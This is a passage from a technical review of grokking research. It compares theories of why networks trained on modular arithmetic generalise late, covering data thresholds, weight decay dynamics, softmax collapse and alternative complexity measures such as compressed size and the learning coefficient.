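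They also guess that many of the partly generalising networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, their middling accuracy was a stage in slow training towards better circuits rather than the stable mixture the theorem describes. The retrained networks are better evidence for stable mixtures, because they settle much faster than networks trained from random weights.

### Different thresholds for different starting points

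Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training, as well as the efficiency of the two circuits, affect which circuits a network finds. One network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach a test accuracy of about 70%, while networks that had already learned the rule and were then retrained reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

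Their mathematical model cannot produce both this gap and stable mixtures. Mixtures are stable only when κ is below 2, but the total loss is then a convex function of the circuits' strengths with a single minimum, so the starting point does not affect the final result. When κ is above 2, the starting point matters, but no mixture is stable. The model must therefore be missing something, and the obvious candidate is that a real network has to learn its circuits, while the model treats them as fixed.

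On the small subsets, networks that started from the rule also always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. Training from scratch had missed a better solution, which the argument for D_crit assumes does not happen. The lower threshold, from retraining, is therefore probably the better estimate of the dataset size at which the best available circuits are equally efficient.

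The starting point has a similar effect in a simpler system. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained three-layer networks without ReLUs to learn two features of their data, using an L2 penalty. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. A network that started with only one feature learned stayed that way for about 5,500 epochs, although learning the other would have lowered its total loss.

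This shows how a starting point can hold a network in a worse solution, but it is only an analogy for the twofold gap. Ersoy and Wiesner did not test how the effect depends on the number of examples near a threshold, and their networks could not memorise. Their networks also needed the random noise from training on small batches to escape, whereas Varma and colleagues used the whole training set for every step.

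### Few direct replications

Few researchers have repeated these experiments. In the closest replication, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They used seven widths from 32 to 64, eleven dataset sizes from 2,000 to 4,000 examples, and eleven seeds for each combination, 847 runs in all. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples for near-perfect test accuracy, and networks of width 32 needed about 4,000.

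Over a range of about 1,000 examples below these sizes, average test accuracy was intermediate. An average over seeds can be intermediate even if every network either succeeds or fails completely, but Huang and colleagues also show a single network that generalised only partly. They did not measure norms at fixed logits, and they use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalise when trained from scratch on too little data. Their results therefore suggest that semi-grokking exists, but they did not test the efficiency measurements or the retraining result. Nobody seems to have published a full replication of either.

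Huang and colleagues also found that a network can generalise because it has too much training data to memorise. A network of width 8 was too small to memorise 3,000 examples. It memorised some of them, then began to generalise, which raised its accuracy on both the training and the test pairs. Its parameter norm rose at the same time. The network could not fit all its training data without the rule, so generalisation did not depend on the rule being more efficient than memorising every example.

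### Thresholds and time limits

Later papers often define the critical size as the smallest dataset on which a network generalised in their experiments. This threshold can depend on how long the networks were trained. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), for example, all 16 networks memorised a quarter of the table for addition modulo 113, about 3,190 pairs, and none generalised within the time allowed. Yet the network described above, which had 1,532 examples, did generalise after about 18 million epochs.

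The same problem affects a result that seems to contradict the theory. *When Data Falls Short* puts the critical size at about 25% of the table and reports generalisation below it. Networks trained from scratch on 20% of the table for modulus 107 failed to generalise within 30,000 steps. Others generalised quickly when they also learned to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already generalised on modulus 113. But 20% of the modulus-107 table is about 2,290 pairs, which may well be above the size at which the rule becomes more efficient. Imitation may simply have helped the networks find the rule sooner.

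Time limits also complicate tests of the prediction about weight decay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on 30% to 97% of the tables for addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of 356 completed runs, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. Nearly all runs with weight decay of 1 or higher did so, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable when weight decay is below about 1, which would contradict Varma and colleagues.

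However, Kataria also found that weaker weight decay delays generalisation. Reducing it from 3 to 0.1 makes the wait about nine times as long according to the fitted formula, so some of the networks that failed might have generalised with more training. The retraining experiments are a better test because the networks start with the rule and either keep it or lose it.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) shows why single runs are also weak evidence about a threshold. Ootani trained an 11,856-parameter transformer on arithmetic with small moduli and counted how many random seeds led to generalisation. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors, changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds but left the overall success rate about the same.

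In the same study, a small network learned one task almost perfectly from 40% of the possible inputs. No network had learned it from about 8%, which had looked like a limit on what such a small network could do. Ootani's networks barely memorised before they generalised, though, so we can learn little from these results about the competition between a complete list and a rule.

### How the threshold grows with the table

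Changing the modulus also tests the theory. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) studied two-layer networks trained on addition modulo M and proved that on the order of M log M random examples are enough to keep the waves of the rotation rule stable as solutions for individual neurons. The full table has M² pairs, so the share a network needs should fall as M grows, and it did in Tian's experiments.

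Near the threshold, both kinds of solution can be stable, and the learning rate can determine which one a network learns. With M = 127 and 20% of the table as training data, Tian's networks learned the rule at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 they learned a solution that did not generalise.

This account explains ungrokking without comparing norms. When the dataset shrinks too far, the rule stops being a stable solution, so further training moves the network away from it. The retraining experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a data threshold exists than that norm causes it.

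In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in two-layer transformers trained on modular addition. They tested 13 prime moduli and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination, and measured how concentrated the network's activations were in a few directions rather than how accurate it was. The transition occurred when about 39% of the addition table was used for training, for all the moduli, and at about 42% in a more detailed follow-up with moduli up to 397. It also became sharper as the modulus grew, which counts against a gradual change, though the data did not show whether networks jump between two distinct states.

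Raising the modulus M from 113 to 397 multiplies the number of examples needed by about 4.4 if that number grows as M log M, but by 12.3 if it is a fixed share of the table. The experiments used different architectures and training methods. Bi and colleagues also stopped training at 40,000 steps, so their boundary may partly reflect that limit.

The efficiency theory could be consistent with either pattern, because D_crit depends on how the norms of the memorising and generalising networks change with the modulus. The rule needs weights for each of the M numbers, so its squared norm might grow roughly in proportion to M. If each memorised example adds about the same amount to the squared norm, D_crit would also grow roughly in proportion to M, which is closer to Tian's result. Measuring both norms at several moduli would test this, but nobody seems to have done it.

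## Why the generalising circuit appears late, and why it can appear without weight decay

A network with plenty of training data may still train for a very long time before its test accuracy rises. Varma and colleagues' third premise, that the network learns the rule more slowly than the list, describes this delay but doesn't explain it. In their simulation, the network learns the rule slowly only because they gave the rule a tiny starting strength. Other theories derive the delay from weight decay, in which case the network fits the data quickly, but weight decay is weak and takes a long time to change the network afterwards.

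### Fitting first, shrinking later

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a two-weight model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2, with squared error and a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the weights. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this sum perfectly, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly.

Musat started the weights at (−1, 1). With very small steps, w₁ + w₂ approaches a final value just under 2, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as e^(−4t), where t is training time. The difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks as e^(−2λt), because the training error depends only on the sum and so only weight decay reduces the difference. The weights therefore first move to about (0, 2), where the model's answer to 3 + 5 is 10. They then drift towards (1, 1), where the answer is very nearly 8. For λ = 0.01, the drift is 200 times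 slower than the first move.

Larger networks behave similarly under squared error. Musat proves that close to the set of all weight settings with zero training loss, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set. The loss therefore pushes the network back whenever it strays from the set, but hardly moves it along the set. Weight decay moves it along the set, in whichever direction lowers the weight norm fastest.

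Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, independently proved a similar result for a broad class of smooth losses. As λ approaches zero, training has two phases:

1. The network follows almost the same path as it would without weight decay, until it reaches a connected set of points where the loss has zero slope.
2. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts along that set by steepest descent on the norm.

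The drift leads to points where, to first order, no direction along the set lowers the norm further. Such a point may be only a local minimum of the norm.

In one of their experiments, a model had to reconstruct a 20-by-20 table of rank 3 from half of its entries. A table of rank 3 is a sum of three simple patterns, each the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. The model could use up to ten patterns, and by about time 1 it had fitted the known entries using more patterns than necessary. With λ = 0.001, the extra patterns began to fade around time 100. By time 10,000, only the three correct patterns remained, and the model filled in the missing entries correctly.

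The theorem is only about optimisation. It explains why a network reaches a small-norm solution late in training, but that solution generalises only if it implements the rule. For modular addition, the efficiency premise supplies the missing step by linking a small norm to the rule.

Musat also tested the drift on addition modulo 37. He simulated the predicted movement of the first layer instead of training a network normally, and gave the second layer the best possible weights at every step, which kept the training loss at exactly zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the first layer developed the circles that the rotation rule needs. Because the training loss was zero throughout, the delay in this simulation cannot come from gradual improvement on the training pairs.

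Neither theorem covers cross-entropy on data that a network can classify perfectly. Without weight decay, the cross-entropy then has no minimum at any finite weights, so there is no zero-loss set to drift along. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) extends part of the argument to common optimisers, including AdamW. It proves that under standard assumptions, each step satisfies

new ‖W‖² ≤ (1 − λ) × old ‖W‖² + ρ

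where λ is the effective rate of decay and ρ is a bounded contribution from the task. Applied repeatedly, this keeps the squared norm from staying above ρ/λ, but it doesn't by itself show that the network takes the steepest path to a smaller norm.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) drops the assumption of infinitely small steps but keeps squared error. It separates the error on the training points from how much the learned function varies between those points. In this account, generalisation comes late when the training error becomes small before the variation has decayed.

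### Why a steady fall in norm can cause a sudden jump

In these theories, the norm falls gradually, but test accuracy in grokking often jumps. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proved that the change in test accuracy can be sharp in networks that start with large weights and train with weak weight decay.

Their proof covers networks whose outputs grow as the Lth power of their weights. Multiplying all the starting weights by a large number α makes the outputs much more sensitive to small changes in the direction of the weights. The network can then fit its training data while barely changing its features, so it behaves like a linear model built on random features. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime, as opposed to the rich regime, in which the features themselves change.

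Weight decay then shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt). For a network with L = 2 and α = 100, the required change in direction develops roughly as follows:

| Training time | Size of weights, relative to α = 1 | Amplification of a change in direction | Change needed to fit the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 10,000 | about 0.01% |
| Half of (ln α)/λ | 10 | 100 | about 1% |
| (ln α)/λ | 1 | 1 | about 100% |

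The norm falls the whole time, but nearly all the change in features comes near the end. Lyu and colleagues prove that the network still acts like the lazy solution at time c(ln α)/λ, for any fixed c below 1. Soon after time (ln α)/λ, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm (in regression) or the largest margin (in classification). With λ = 0.0001 and α = 100, the switch comes at a time of about 46,000. Halving λ doubles that time, while doubling α adds only 15%.

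They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 by plain gradient descent. It reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after roughly ten million. At their learning rate and weight decay, a time of 1/λ corresponds to five million steps, so the jump came on about that timescale.

A network can also move late in training from a solution that generalises to one that does not. On an artificial classification task, Lyu and colleagues chose data that suited the lazy solution. Their model reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets, but its test accuracy fell to nearly 50% with further training, which they call "misgrokking". The training data did not change, unlike in the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced by removing training examples.

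### Measured waiting times

If weight decay alone determines the delay between memorising and generalising, the delay should be inversely proportional to the weight decay strength, λ. Manir and Rupa measured this delay in four-layer networks trained on addition modulo 97 by gradient descent with momentum. They used three random starting points for each setting and stopped each run at 400,000 steps. The last column, which is not in their paper, should be constant if the prediction holds.

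| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Mean delay (steps) | λ × delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19.4 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22.0 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 22.7 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25.3 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (never memorised) | – | – |

The product changes by less than a third while λ rises 20-fold, which is good support for the two-phase theory. The theory also explains the first row, because at λ = 0.00001 the delay should be about two million steps, five times as long as the runs lasted. The runs were too short to support Manir and Rupa's conclusion that too little weight decay prevents generalisation.

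AdamW follows the prediction less closely. Kataria fitted a formula to the 297 runs that generalised:

time to generalise ∝ (width)^−0.27 × (share of the table used for training)^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

According to this fit, doubling the training data cuts the time by about three quarters, while doubling λ cuts it by only about a third. In the 14 tracked runs with a clear delay, the weight norm at generalisation was typically 42% of its value at memorisation. If weight decay alone had shrunk the weights, the time would be inversely proportional to both λ and the learning rate, so both exponents would be −1.

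Part of the shortfall may arise because the fit leaves out runs that never generalised, which were most common with weak weight decay, and includes the time spent memorising. AdamW also rescales the gradient, which changes its direction. The gradient can then move the network along the zero-loss set as well as back towards it, so weight decay alone no longer determines how fast the network moves along the set.

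The large effect of data fits the efficiency argument, though it is not part of the two-phase theorems. A longer list of memorised examples needs a larger norm, so weight decay creates stronger pressure to replace it.

Other design choices also affect the delay. With the same weight decay and learning rate, Manir and Rupa's networks took about four times as long with ReLU as with GELU, a smooth alternative to it. Transformers took 1.11 times as long as layered networks in the first comparison, and 1.90 times when each type had its best weight decay. Both transformer ratios are uncertain because the transformers' delays varied widely.

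Manir and Rupa also report that four-layer networks fail to grok without extra stabilisation, but depth may have had little to do with the failures. All five of their first four-layer networks failed, while a wider version with a quarter of the weight decay and a higher learning rate grokked from all five starting points. In a later experiment, they attribute the failure of the first settings to weight decay that was too strong for memorisation.

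### Too little and too much weight decay

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) covers a wider range of settings. Verma trained four-layer transformers on half of the table for addition modulo 97 with AdamW, in 210 runs. Below a weight decay of about 0.016, almost none generalised. Between 0.1 and 2.0, 90% to 100% did, and the time needed fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs. At a weight decay of 10, all the attention heads collapsed into identical patterns and the networks did not generalise.

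The lower threshold depends on how long the runs last. It also varied with architecture, from 0.014 for Mamba, a type of network without attention, to 0.051 for a layered network. Above the upper limit, decay is too strong for the network to maintain any useful circuit, and more training would not help. This limit depends on the network's size. A transformer with 85 million parameters collapsed at a weight decay of 1.0, while one with 0.82 million reliably generalised at that value.

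Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, and four of them stopped generalising. The two-phase theory does not predict this, because a network that has drifted to a low norm should stay there. But the theory assumes infinitely small steps, and AdamW can become unstable with steps of finite size.

### Networks that generalise without a delay

Some networks generalise without a delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye tested whether two separately measured speeds predict which networks show a delay. They trained small transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime. For each size, they measured how long a network took to learn the division rule and how long an identical network took to memorise the same number of random answers.

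Small networks learned the rule first and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole list. Memorising gets much faster as a network grows, so above a certain size it is faster than learning the rule, and the delay appears. Across ten primes, the size at which memorising and learning the rule took equally long had a correlation of 0.99 with the smallest size at which all ten random starting points led to a delay.

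This supports Varma and colleagues' speed premise, but the predicted size was typically 48% too high, and the error varied with the task and training settings. Song and Ye extrapolated the fitted times and predicted that no size would show a consistent delay for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Tests with different depths and scales of starting weights were inconclusive because too few gave a measurable crossing point. The missing result on starting weights is unfortunate because the theory of lazy and rich training makes its clearest predictions there.

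The measured time to learn the rule isn't independent of memorisation either. A network learning division may memorise some pairs along the way, which could speed up or slow down its learning of the rule.

### Learning new features without weight decay

As λ approaches zero, the waiting time in the two-phase theory approaches infinity. In Musat's two-weight example, a model without weight decay would stay at (0, 2) forever. Yet Power and colleagues' million-step division run generalised without weight decay, and *When Data Falls Short* reports similar runs in which the norm rose throughout.

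Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, explain such cases by slow changes in features. A network first fits its data with the features it has from its random start, then gradually learns better ones. Weight decay can speed up this transition but is not necessary for it, and the norm need not fall. They expect a delay under three conditions:

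- The starting features suit the task badly, so the first solution generalises poorly.
- The network starts in the lazy regime. Multiplying its outputs by a large constant has this effect, since small changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data.
- The training set is large enough to determine the rule, but small enough that a network can fit it without the rule.

Their main example is a two-layer network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent on squared error, with no weight decay. Andrey Gromov had already reported in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) that two-layer networks grokked with squared error and no regularisation.

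These results seem to contradict Boursier and colleagues, who believe that grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The disagreement probably depends on what counts as having fitted the data. Once the squared error is exactly zero, its gradient is zero too, and gradient descent stops. But a network can have a very low training error, or perfect training accuracy, long before that. Training on the small remaining error can still change the network's features, and according to Kumar and colleagues, the late improvement happens during this period.

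A change of features is also compatible with two competing circuits, since the lazy solution can be the memorising circuit and the learned features the generalising one. The disagreement is about why the generalising circuit replaces the memorising one. Varma and colleagues attribute this to a difference in norm, while Kumar and colleagues argue that it can happen simply because the generalising solution reduces the remaining training error.

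### Growing margins

With cross-entropy, training never runs out of error to reduce, and this creates a preference for efficient circuits even without weight decay. For a network whose logits grow as the Lth power of its weights, the normalised margin is

smallest lead of a right answer over a wrong one / ‖θ‖^L

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in *Gradient descent maximizes the margin of homogeneous neural networks* (2019) that, once such a network classifies its training data well enough, gradient descent tends to increase this ratio. In the long run, the direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin.

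Maximising the lead at a fixed norm is the same problem as minimising the norm at a fixed lead. Varma and colleagues' comparison of circuits at equal logits is similar, but uses the average logit instead of the smallest lead. Margin growth could therefore have favoured the rule in *When Data Falls Short*, even though the norm rose. Morwani and colleagues (2024) also showed in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that, for modular addition, the two-layer networks with the largest margin are made of the same kind of waves as the rotation rule.

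However, the pressure weakens quickly as the lead grows. The cross-entropy on an example with lead m is about e^(−m), so in a simple linear classifier the lead grows only as the logarithm of training time. Raising it from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10. This fits another result from Lyu and colleagues. Without weight decay, their network still eventually learned modular addition perfectly, but its test accuracy no longer jumped.

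### When softmax stops the training

Many networks trained without weight decay never generalise, and Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors can cause this. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. Softmax adds the exponentials of the logits, and with two possible answers, rounding removes the smaller exponential from the sum once the right logit exceeds the other by more than about 17. Softmax then returns a probability of exactly 1 for the right answer, so the computed loss and the gradient for the right logit are both 0.

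Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse". Networks reach it because, after they memorise the training data, their updates mostly enlarge their existing weights. To prevent the collapse, the researchers replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. With this function, networks grokked without weight decay.

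On this account, weight decay may help because it keeps the logits small enough for training to continue, even if it doesn't affect which rule the network learns. The replacement for softmax changes the loss as well as the rounding. With logits of 10 and −10, softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about 2 in a billion, while the replacement gives it about 0.8%, so the network has far more error left to learn from. Higher-precision arithmetic is a cleaner remedy because it leaves the loss unchanged. With 64-bit numbers, the collapse starts when the correct answer's logit leads by about 37.

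In a second experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that points along the current weights. The networks then generalised with little delay. This fits the efficiency argument well, because if a network's norm can hardly grow, it can lower its loss only by finding weights that produce larger leads at the same norm.

### Several pressures at once

Varma and colleagues suggest that networks can generalise without weight decay because gradient descent also pushes them towards the generalising circuit. If so, generalisation would take longer with less weight decay, but would still happen with none.

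This reply is hard to refute, because an unspecified extra pressure could explain almost any run. To make it testable, we can write the delay as c/(λ + b), where c is a constant, λ is the weight decay and b is the strength of the extra pressure in the same units as λ. For Manir and Rupa's layered networks, b = 0.00002 fits the averages about as well as b = 0. But without weight decay, the formula predicts a delay of about 1.3 million steps if b = 0.00002, and no generalisation if b = 0. Runs of several million steps could distinguish the two values, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough to avoid softmax collapse.

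If the delay levels off, measuring the norm at equal logits would help identify the extra pressure. If margin growth is the cause, this norm should fall as the network generalises, even if the total norm rises. The lazy-to-rich account doesn't require this fall, but it predicts that changing the scale of the outputs changes the delay even without weight decay, because that scale controls how much the features must change to fit the data.

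Squared error is another useful test because it has no softmax and doesn't favour ever-larger margins. Gromov's networks grokked modular arithmetic when trained with squared error, so neither softmax collapse nor margin growth fully explains grokking on that task. Measuring the norm of such networks at equal outputs, before and after they generalise, would show whether they still move to a more efficient circuit when the loss doesn't directly favour a small norm.

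## Whether parameter norm is the right measure

A network can raise its norm just by becoming more confident. Comparing norms at equal outputs corrects for this, but two networks can give identical outputs and still have different norms. The norm may therefore be only a proxy for the circuit's complexity, and other measures may correlate more closely with generalisation.

### Same function, different norm

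Ongie and Parhi's rescaling of a single ReLU neuron also works for whole layers. In a network with two layers of weights and a ReLU between them, we can double the first layer's weights and biases and halve the second layer's weights without changing the outputs. If each layer's squared norm was 50, the total rises from 100 to 4 × 50 + 50/4 = 212.5.

In general, let the layers have squared norms A and B. Multiplying the first layer by c and dividing the second by c gives

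‖θ‖² = c²A + B/c²

which is lowest, at 2√(AB), when the two layers have equal norms. If a memorising network with the same logits on the training pairs has a squared norm of 150, the norm ranks the first network as the simpler one before the doubling and as the more complex one after it. An attention head has the same freedom, since doubling its query weights and halving its key weights leaves its scores unchanged.

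Training restricts this freedom. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between the two layers' squared norms stays constant without weight decay and shrinks as e^(−2αt) with weight decay. A long run with weight decay therefore ends near the lowest-norm rescaling of its function, as a fair comparison of circuits requires. Without weight decay, any imbalance in the starting weights persists, so the final norm is a less reliable measure of complexity. Even with weight decay, part of the fall in norm after memorisation may come from the layers' norms becoming more equal while the circuit stays the same.

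*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) gives the starker example of a deep network without nonlinear steps, which always computes a single weighted sum even though its norm can take almost any value.

### Penalties other than weight decay

Penalties other than the L2 norm can also produce late generalisation, or grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. They penalised either the sum of squared weights (L2), the sum of absolute weights (L1) or the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and favours low rank. All three penalties led to grokking, and weakening any of them lengthened the delay. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of penalties, the second phase of training takes a number of steps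 proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength), so the two-phase theory doesn't depend on the L2 norm.

Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose even though the network generalised. A penalty that concentrates weight in a few places can raise the L2 norm. For example, four weights of 0.5 have the same absolute sum as a single weight of 2, but their squares add up to 1 instead of 4. The result shows that a network can generalise without its L2 norm falling. It is weaker evidence about the efficiency premise, because the curves show the raw norm and the logits may have grown too.

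All three penalties work on addition, so that task cannot show whether they favour the same solutions, but two linear problems can. In the first, Notsawo and colleagues asked a model to find a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements, each a weighted sum of the numbers. Infinitely many lists fit the measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and recovered the true list much later. With weight decay alone, the error sometimes dropped abruptly but the model still had the wrong list, which they call "grokking without understanding". They prove that weight decay cannot recover the part of the true list that is perpendicular to all the measurement vectors. For 30 random measurements of 100 numbers, that part averages 70% of the list's squared length.

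A version with two numbers shows why. Suppose the true pair is (0, 1) and the only known fact is a₁ + 2a₂ = 2. Of the pairs that fit, the true one has the smallest sum of absolute values, but (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.8 compared with 1 for the true pair. The outcome is reversed in Musat's two-weight model, where the training data require w₁ + w₂ = 2. The L2 penalty is smallest at the correct weights, (1, 1). The L1 penalty doesn't single them out, because (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) all have absolute values that sum to 2.

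The second problem was to complete a 10-by-10 table of rank 2 from 70 of its entries. A nuclear-norm penalty succeeded, while an L1 penalty failed unless the table was extremely sparse. Weight decay applied directly to the entries would eventually set every unknown entry to zero, but Boursier and colleagues completed a low-rank table using only weight decay by storing the table as a product of two matrices. The smallest possible sum of the squared entries of two such matrices is twice the table's nuclear norm.

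Depth has a similar effect on the sparse lists. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote each number as a product of several weights, a small L2 penalty did lead to late recovery. This agrees with a theorem by Kolb and colleagues that weight decay on two weights acts as an L1 penalty on their product, and that longer products favour sparsity even more. So the same weight decay can favour spread-out, sparse or low-rank solutions, depending on how the network multiplies its weights.

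### Counting linear pieces

Liu and colleagues measure the function's shape instead of the weights. A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active, and a network that needs fewer distinct linear rules is simpler in this sense. Their "linear mapping number" extends the idea to networks with smooth activations:

1. Pick a layer and two examples. Move in a straight line from one example's activations to the other's, in 21 evenly spaced points, and measure how nearly each logit follows a straight line. A score of 1 means perfectly straight.
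2. Do this for every pair and collect the average scores in a table.
3. Scale the sizes of the table's eigenvalues to add up to 1, treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy S in bits. The linear mapping number is 2^S.

If the examples fall into c equal groups, with scores of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the result is c. Rescaling two adjacent ReLU layers doesn't change this result. Multiplying all the logits by 5 doesn't change it either, because a straight line stays straight when scaled.

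Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 80% of all inputs for three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and XOR of five-digit binary numbers. On addition, the network had memorised its training examples by step 200 and generalised around step 7,600. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, and plotting it against test loss gave nearly a straight line. The L2 norm was also related to test loss, but the plot was a complicated curve.

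After the XOR network generalised, its linear mapping number rose briefly and then fell again, with turning points at 15 and 20, a change that the norm did not show. These numbers equal 5 × 3 and 5 × 4. At each of the five positions, a network can treat the four possible pairs of bits separately, or it can treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same case, which leaves three cases. Liu and colleagues, who noticed the match, suggest that the network switched between these two solutions, but they did not look for either in the weights.

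The measure tracked the hidden progress only at the first hidden layer; at the embedding and the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorisation. It can also be low for a useless network, because networks are close to linear at the start of training. Its closer match to the test loss in three tasks is evidence that it measures progress better, but does not show that training selects circuits because they have few linear pieces.

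### Compressed size

Weight decay limits how large a weight can be but not how precisely the network sets it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) describes the information a weight can hold as log(λ/δ), where λ is its largest possible size and δ the smallest difference that matters. Halving λ reduces this by one bit per weight if δ stays fixed, but leaves it unchanged if δ halves too.

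They therefore estimated description length directly. For each snapshot of a network, they replaced the weight matrices with low-rank approximations where that saved space and rounded the numbers, searching for the combination that compressed best while changing the training loss by less than a chosen tolerance. They then compressed the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor. The size of the compressed file is an upper bound on the network's complexity, and approximating the weights first made it 30 to 40 times smaller than compressing the raw weights would have.

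They applied this to transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The compressed size of regularised networks rose during memorisation and fell as test accuracy improved. Unregularised networks did not generalise, and their compressed size stayed large.

The weight norm also falls when networks generalise on such tasks, so the fall in compressed size does not by itself favour one measure over the other. The main curves come from networks trained with weight decay, noise in their weights and a penalty on effective rank. The noise and the penalty push the network towards weights that tolerate rounding and low-rank approximation, the two properties the compression relies on. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed by rounding alone, they could not see the rise and fall in compressed size in the weight-decayed networks for addition and subtraction. They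 interpret this as a sign that the bound from rounding alone was too loose.

The usual tolerance, an increase of 1 in training loss, was also loose. If a network's loss starts near zero, that increase reduces the typical probability of a right answer to about 37%. The pattern held at other tolerances, but no network's compressed size was small enough to guarantee anything about its test error. Rescaling can also change the measure, because all layers are rounded in steps of the same size.

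### The learning coefficient during grokking

Rescaling does not affect the local learning coefficient, because rescaling multiplies the volume of good weight settings by a constant and the coefficient depends only on how fast that volume shrinks. Rescaling does change the curvature, a more familiar measure of how precisely the weights must be set. For the loss (uv − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) both give zero loss and have a coefficient of 1/2, but the summed curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, 1/4).

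Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) made early estimates of the learning coefficient at a hackathon, reported in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. A commenter on their post could not find the point on the curve where generalisation began, and suspected that the coefficient rose because the training loss fell.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) provide clearer measurements in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained two-layer networks whose units square their inputs on addition modulo 53, from 100 random starts. The coefficient, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined while training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy rose sharply. The summed curvature moved with it until the end of grokking, after which the coefficient kept falling while the curvature rose. Cullen and colleagues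 think that weight decay was simplifying the network further while the directions that still mattered became steeper.

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the coefficient, but these don't explain the decline, so the evidence for it comes from the measurements. For modulus p and K hidden units, the formula for a typical generalising network is K(3p − 1)/2, which is 80,896 for the network above. The formula for a memorising network gives between about 2,800 and 27,136. The generalising value is higher, partly because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and so counts only the output weights. They do allow for networks that use only some of their units. The generalising value could be the lower one if the trained network effectively used fewer than 344 of its 1,024 units, and would certainly be lower if it used fewer than 36.

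In further experiments, the final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalised. A wide network that has learned the rule could therefore have a higher coefficient than a narrow one that has memorised the list. The coefficient, like the norm, is most useful for comparing snapshots of a single network.

Other work connects the coefficient to compressed size. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that a code exists in which n data points take about λ log n more than the shortest possible average length, where λ is the learning coefficient. A less formal argument then gives the precision that a network of d weights needs if rounding may raise its loss by at most ε:

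bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

For ε = 0.01, a network in which every weight matters fully (λ = d/2) needs about 3.3 bits per weight, and a network with a quarter of that λ needs about 0.8.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with public training snapshots, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each snapshot, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large range of training, the number of rounding levels required rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98. However, both quantities increased during training, and any two steadily rising quantities will correlate. The researchers also warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings used and probably differ from the true values. Their main experiment leaves out the weight norm, so it shows that two alternatives to the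 norm agree, but not that either is better.

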